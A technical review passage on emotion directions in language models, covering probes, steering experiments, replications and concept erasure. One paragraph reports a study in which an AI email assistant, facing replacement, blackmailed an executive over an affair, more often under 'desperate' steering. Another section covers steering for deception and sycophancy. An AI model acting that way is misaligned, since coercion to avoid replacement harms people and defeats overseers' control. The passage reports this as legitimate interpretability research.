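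van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extracted vectors from two other models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each of them. The correlations for pleasantness reached 0.76 and 0.83. For intensity, they reached 0.45 with the stories by Gemma but stayed below 0.21 with those by Apertus, whichever model read them. A pattern describes how an emotion appears in a particular set of texts, and another set may give a different pattern.

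*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared vectors from stories that a model wrote itself with vectors from passages it only read. The vectors from the model's own stories were more distinct from each other. In SmolLM2 1.7B, for example, their average cosine was 0.36, compared with 0.67 for the passages. Both methods use differences of means, so the comparison doesn't test weights. The methods also differed in the number of texts per emotion (ten stories versus three passages) and in the token at which Jeong recorded the activations. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) points out that Jeong's design also doesn't show how much of the difference is due to numerical precision.

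Jeong found no negative cosines between opposite emotions, and the lowest value for happy and sad was 0.32. Sofroniew and colleagues did find negative cosines between opposites such as joy and sadness. Jeong attributes the lack of negative values to activations in small models all pointing in roughly the same direction. The choice of what to subtract probably contributes too. Jeong presents subtracting the average of neutral texts as Anthropic's method, but Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over emotions.

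Suppose that, relative to neutral text, happy stories are at (3, 1) and sad ones at (3, −1), where the shared 3 reflects that both are emotional. Their cosine is 0.8. If we subtract their average, (3, 0), the vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine is −1, although the model hasn't changed. A shared component may also partly explain why *Under Pressure* found a cosine of 0.957 between the directions for urgency and for seeking approval, since it measured every direction from a calm version of the prompt.

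The direction also depends on the label. In dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues calculated one set of vectors for the speaker's emotion and another for the other person's. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles, although the emotions were related to each other in similar ways within each set. A language model may therefore have several directions for fear, depending on whose fear it is.

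No study appears to have compared the weights and the pattern of the same emotion in a language model. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* comes closest, since it applied both logistic regression and a difference of means to the same film reviews, but its labels were only positive and negative. Researchers who have already trained emotion probes could make the comparison by multiplying each probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. The difference could be large, since Mehrafarin and Konstas found angles of more than 70 degrees for reasoning, but their result does not show how large it is for emotions.

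## What does steering with an emotion direction show about causes?

A probe can show that a language model's activations contain information about fear, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test this by *steering*, in which they add a multiple of an emotion direction to the residual stream while the model runs. They then see whether the output differs from a run on the same text without the addition. Because they choose what to add, no hidden common cause can explain a difference in output.

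The experiment is evidence about the effect of adding the vector. Whether it is also evidence about the effect of fear depends on how the vector relates to the fear signal and to what the model's later layers respond to.

### Weights, pattern and readout

Let y be a number that the model computes at the end, such as how much more strongly it favours the word "afraid" than the word "calm". If we add a small vector v to the activations at one layer, y changes by approximately

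Δy ≈ r·v = r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + … + r_M v_M

Each entry of the *readout* vector r is the change in y when the corresponding feature rises by one unit. Steering therefore measures r·v, and r can differ from both the probe's weights and the pattern.

In the earlier example with two correlated features, only x₁ carried the fear signal, and x₂ helped the decoder by cancelling noise. The pattern is a = (1, 0). The best weights, rescaled to a length of 1, are w = (1, 2)/√5, or about (0.45, 0.89). The table shows the effect of adding each vector to the activations of three imaginary models.

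| Readout r | Effect of adding the pattern | Effect of adding the weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.45 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.89 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2.24 |

The model with the readout (1, 0) responds only to the feature that carries the fear signal, and adding the pattern changes its output more than adding the weights does. The model with the readout (0, 1) ignores that feature, so its fear signal doesn't affect the output. Adding the pattern leaves this model's output unchanged, as it should, but adding the weights changes the output through x₂. A researcher who steered with the weights would wrongly conclude that this model acts on its fear signal.

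The model with the readout (1, 2) combines the features as the best decoder does, and steering with the weights is more than twice as effective. Such a readout is plausible because a model that predicts text also benefits from cancelling noise. Among vectors of equal length, the one parallel to the readout r has the largest effect, so a large steering effect does not show that a vector describes the emotion well.

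The effect of adding the pattern *a* is easier to interpret than the effect of adding the decoder weights. When the fear signal rises by one unit, the activations change by *a* on average, so *r·a* estimates how that change affects the output. Adding the weights usually creates a combination of activations that more fear would not produce.

Very different vectors can also have the same effect. We can change v by adding any vector at right angles to r, and r·v stays the same. With 4,096 coordinates, there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to r. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) extend this argument from a single number to the model's scores for all possible next words. They also compared a difference of means with a first principal component for five traits in two models. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B,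 the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but their effects on the text differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This small difference is surprising only if both vectors clearly change the text, because two vectors with no effect would also show little difference.

### Anthropic's preference experiment

Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test whether emotion vectors influence the choices of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the activities in each pair, presented in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. They then used the choices to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important was rated 2465, and helping someone defraud elderly people was rated 583.

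Before steering, the researchers measured how strongly each emotion vector was active on the words describing each activity. This measure correlated with the ratings at 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". They then split the activities into two halves. They added an emotion vector to the middle-layer activations on the words of one half, left the other half unchanged, and repeated the comparisons. They tested 35 vectors this way, one at a time.

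The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 212 points means winning about 77 percent of comparisons. Across the 35 vectors, the change in ratings correlated at 0.85 with the correlations measured before steering.

This is good evidence that adding these vectors affects the model's choices. The description of the experiment doesn't mention a comparison with random directions, but a general disturbance would be unlikely to match the earlier correlations, with some vectors raising ratings and others lowering them.

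The experiment also shows that a probe can predict a preference from activations in layers where changing those activations has little effect on the choice. The correlations for "blissful" and "hostile" were about the same in every layer the researchers examined, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones.

It is less clear why the ratings changed. Steering may have altered what the model took the activity to be. When the researchers asked the model to describe the fraud against elderly people while steering with "blissful" at a strength of 0.3 (an added vector 0.3 times as long as the average activation), it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, the description no longer mentioned fraud and was about brightening someone's day. The higher rating may therefore be partly a rating of a different activity.

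The push was also probably far larger than any change that occurs in the model without steering. Across the 64 activities, the measured "blissful" activity ranged only from about −0.02 to 0.04. If these values are also fractions of the activations' length, as their size suggests, a strength of 0.5 is almost nine times that range. The linear formula may not hold for such a large change.

The experiment is stronger evidence for an effect of pleasantness than for separate effects of 35 emotions, because the 35 vectors are not independent tests. How well an emotion's activity predicted preference depended largely on how pleasant the emotion is, with a correlation of 0.76. Suppose each vector is a multiple cᵢ of one pleasantness direction u, plus a part that does not affect the choice. The effect of each vector is then cᵢ(r·u), so the effects correlate with pleasantness whether or not the model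 distinguishes bliss from pride.

Another experiment by the same researchers avoids some of these problems. An early version of the model, acting as an email assistant, learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72 percent, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone cannot explain the results. The "angry" vector increased blackmail only up to a strength of about 0.025. With stronger steering, the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it.

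The vectors came from stories, so they might also have contained typical story events. To check, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the steered model what had just happened. It did not invent events from the stories and usually replied that the conversation had only begun. This makes it less likely that the vectors work by adding plot details, but they may still contain subtler features that go along with an emotion.

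### A different result in an open model

Hong (2026) repeated the procedure with Llama 3.1 8B in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, using the same number of stories and emotions. The correlations before steering were similar to those in Claude, at 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". But steering with "content" lowered the ratings by 4.6 points, and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Only 3 of the 35 vectors changed the ratings in the expected direction, and the correlation between the pre-steering correlations and the steering effects was −0.962, compared with 0.85 in Claude.

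Hong treats the strong correlation as confirmation of "robust causal structure" and attributes the reversed sign to the model's safety training. He argues that steering with a pleasant emotion makes unsafe and unpleasant activities much less attractive, which lowers the average. An earlier trial supports this explanation, since it used only four of the eight categories of activity, without the unsafe ones, and all ten vectors tested had the expected sign. If the explanation is right, the readout depends on the text, and the same vector can make one activity more attractive and another less so.

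However, a correlation does not show how large the effects are. If all the vectors differ mainly in pleasantness, even tiny effects can correlate almost perfectly, either positively or negatively. Hong attributes the small changes to Llama's narrower range of ratings, which the report puts at 3.6 times smaller than Claude's. But the change for the main positive emotion was about 46 times smaller, so the range explains only part of the difference.

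The choice of layer could explain more of the difference. Hong steered a single layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, while Sofroniew and colleagues steered several middle layers and found little effect outside them. Llama's preferences may therefore depend on emotion directions in layers that Hong did not steer. Repeating the experiment layer by layer would test this. So far, the replication confirms that emotion vectors predict preferences in another model, but not that the vectors affect those preferences in the same way.

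### When steering damages the text

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* also tested its probes by steering. It took the weights of a logistic regression that separated anger from joy and added them at three of the 80 layers of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The prompt was "Write one sentence." Three people rated each sentence's tone and coherence from 1 to 10 without knowing which direction had produced it.

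| Steering towards | Tone (10 = very positive) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Anger | 1.07 | 2.47 |

Steering towards joy and steering towards anger both changed the tone as intended, but steering towards anger made the text almost unintelligible, and about 40 percent of the recognisable words were swear words. Steering by way of the direction for neutral text did not make the sentences more coherent. The anger vector is the joy vector with its sign reversed, so under the linear formula, their effects should be equal and opposite. But the model kept working normally only when steered towards joy, so at least the anger result lies outside the range where the formula applies.

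The paper concludes that such directions are actively involved in how the model generates emotion. The results for joy support the weaker claim that adding the weights makes a sentence more positive. Because the researchers steered with weights, the effect could come partly from features that carry no emotion signal, as in the model with the readout (0, 1). The experiment had no random directions or unsteered sentences for comparison.

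Jeong steered nine small models with differences of means. An independent emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 pairs of texts, but the quality of the text depended heavily on the model. One measure of quality is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. As the steering strength rose from 0.005 to 0.05, perplexity rose from 30 to 52 in GPT-2 but from 15 to 1,870 in the base version of Llama-3.2 3B. The Gemma-3 models began to repeat themselves instead. Repetition makes text more predictable, so low perplexity does not guarantee good text.

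Jeong also reports that activity along the emotion vector increased in every model. This is weak evidence, because adding v to x raises vᵀx by vᵀv for any vector, including a random one. The classifier is a better test because it evaluates the text. The change in its results can be abrupt. When Jeong steered an aggressive text by GPT-2 towards calm, its estimated probability of anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041 between strengths of 0.01 and 0.02.

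Steering can also fail without damaging the text. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used differences of means to steer Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Some behaviours were easy to steer, others hardly changed, and some individual answers moved in the wrong direction. Steering worked better when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and when the two classes overlapped little along the vector.

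Too little data probably doesn't explain the failures. In most of the sets, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs, and Braun used 250. The thesis suggests instead that a single straight direction describes some behaviours poorly. So if steering with a "guilt" vector failed, the model might still use information about guilt.

### Steering with weights or with averages

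Several studies have compared steering with decoder weights to steering with differences of means, though for behaviours other than emotion. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trace the comparison back to inference-time intervention, a 2023 method for making a model's answers more truthful. In that work, steering with a difference of means worked much better than steering with the weights of a logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark later found that a difference of means also had the larger effect on whether a model judged a statement to be true, although their logistic regression was the better classifier in a 7-billion-parameter model.

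Bajwa and Poesio repeated the comparison in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. They had the model read a conversation without the behaviour and answer whether the behaviour was present. They steered only the activations on the conversation. A score of 0 means steering did not change the answer, and a score of 1 means it changed the answer as much as replacing the conversation with one that showed the behaviour.

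For high stakes, the difference of means scored 1.34 on an unfamiliar kind of conversation, while logistic regression scored 0.32. For deception, they scored 1.53 and 0.13 on conversations like those used to calculate the vectors. On one set of unfamiliar scenarios, they scored only 0.05 and −0.09, so the logistic regression weights pushed the answer slightly the wrong way.

The methods ranked differently for sycophancy. The best vector, which reached 0.77 on unfamiliar material, came from a logistic regression that also learned which tokens to weight most. The vector from ordinary logistic regression had almost no effect, and the difference of means gave erratic results, including −0.92 at half the strength. The sycophantic and honest replies in the training data differed mainly in their last word, so averaging over all tokens diluted the difference. The ranking may therefore depend more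 on which tokens each method used than on whether it used regression weights or averages.

The method may also have favoured the difference of means. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each vector to close the gap between the average activations with and without the behaviour. A vector that points in another direction closes only the part of the gap that lies along it, so it has to be shorter. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median cosine of 0.30 between the two directions for reasoning in the same model. At that cosine, the weight vector would be only 30 percent as long as the difference of means. Bajwa and Poesio also chose which layers to steer by testing the difference of means, which they acknowledge as a slight bias. Neither the scaling nor the choice of layers explains why steering with the weights sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

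For some concepts, the choice of direction hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine between the directions was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. The cosine was lowest where the two classes overlapped most, which is also where a decoder gains most from cancelling noise.

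A vector can also change one output without changing another. In the tests on unfamiliar material, steering changed the model's answers about a conversation but did little to increase the behaviour in the model's own replies. The clearest exception was sycophancy, where the difference-of-means vector raised the behaviour score from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10 at one strength, while coherence fell to about 4. Each output has its own readout, so showing that a vector changes whether a model recognises fear in a text is not evidence that it changes how the model acts.

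### Removing an emotion signal

Steering usually shows what happens when researchers add to a signal. To find out whether a model depends on the signal it already has, they can remove it, which is called *concept erasure*. The encoding model x = aŝ + ε suggests how to do this. If ŝ is the output of a least-squares decoder and a is its pattern, the residual

ε = x − aŝ

has no covariance with the label, so a linear decoder can't recover the emotion from it. This is the formula behind LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which changes the activations as little as possible while removing everything that a linear decoder could use. It needs both vectors, since the weights measure how much of the signal is present and the pattern determines what to subtract.

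In the example with two features, ŝ is x₁ + 2x₂ and the pattern is (1, 0). Subtracting aŝ leaves (−2x₂, x₂), which contains no fear signal. If a researcher instead removed the part of the activations that lies along the weights, only the combination 2x₁ − x₂ would remain. Its correlation with the label is 0.79, almost as high as the 0.83 for x₁ alone. If the model's behaviour then stayed the same, the researcher might conclude that the model does not need the fear signal, although most of the signal would still be there.

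Even after complete linear erasure, the model may still store the same information in a non-linear form, or later layers may recover it from other tokens. Unchanged behaviour may therefore mean that something else took over, as with the silenced brain area in the monkey experiment. If the behaviour does change, the researcher should also remove an unrelated direction with similar variance, to check whether losing any part of the activations would have had the same effect.

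### Comparisons that a causal claim needs

Steering experiments usually use a random direction of equal length as the control, to test whether any push of that size would change the output. This is a weak test in a large model, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost every other direction. With 4,096 coordinates, its cosine with the readout is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If dark scenes accompany fear in the training stories, a vector for darkness would easily beat a random direction without representing fear.

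A stricter control is therefore to steer with a direction for something that tends to accompany the emotion, or for another equally unpleasant emotion. For a vector made of probe weights, the researcher can also steer with only the part at right angles to the pattern. In the example with two features, this part is (0, 0.89). If it changes the output about as much as the full weights do, the effect does not come from the fear signal. It would help rule out a general breakdown to test several strengths, including ones within the model's normal range, and to check that the text stays coherent.

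Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, controlled for the possibility that steering works only by changing the words a model writes and then reads. They calculated a vector from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, removed the main components of neutral text from it, and tested it in seven open models. Without steering, each model wrote six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". They then ran the text through the model again and steered it only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking the model to choose a zone.

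The text was the same in every condition, and only the KV cache differed. This cache holds the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier tokens and uses when it processes later ones. In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely, with larger effects from stronger steering. Random directions of equal length had much smaller effects, centred near zero.

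This is stronger evidence for an internal effect than a change in tone, but it does not show what the vector represents. The effect was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit. Steering also changed the models' predictions of what someone who had never been to either zone would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the pleasantness seems to be stored as a property of the zone, not as a record of the models' own feelings there.
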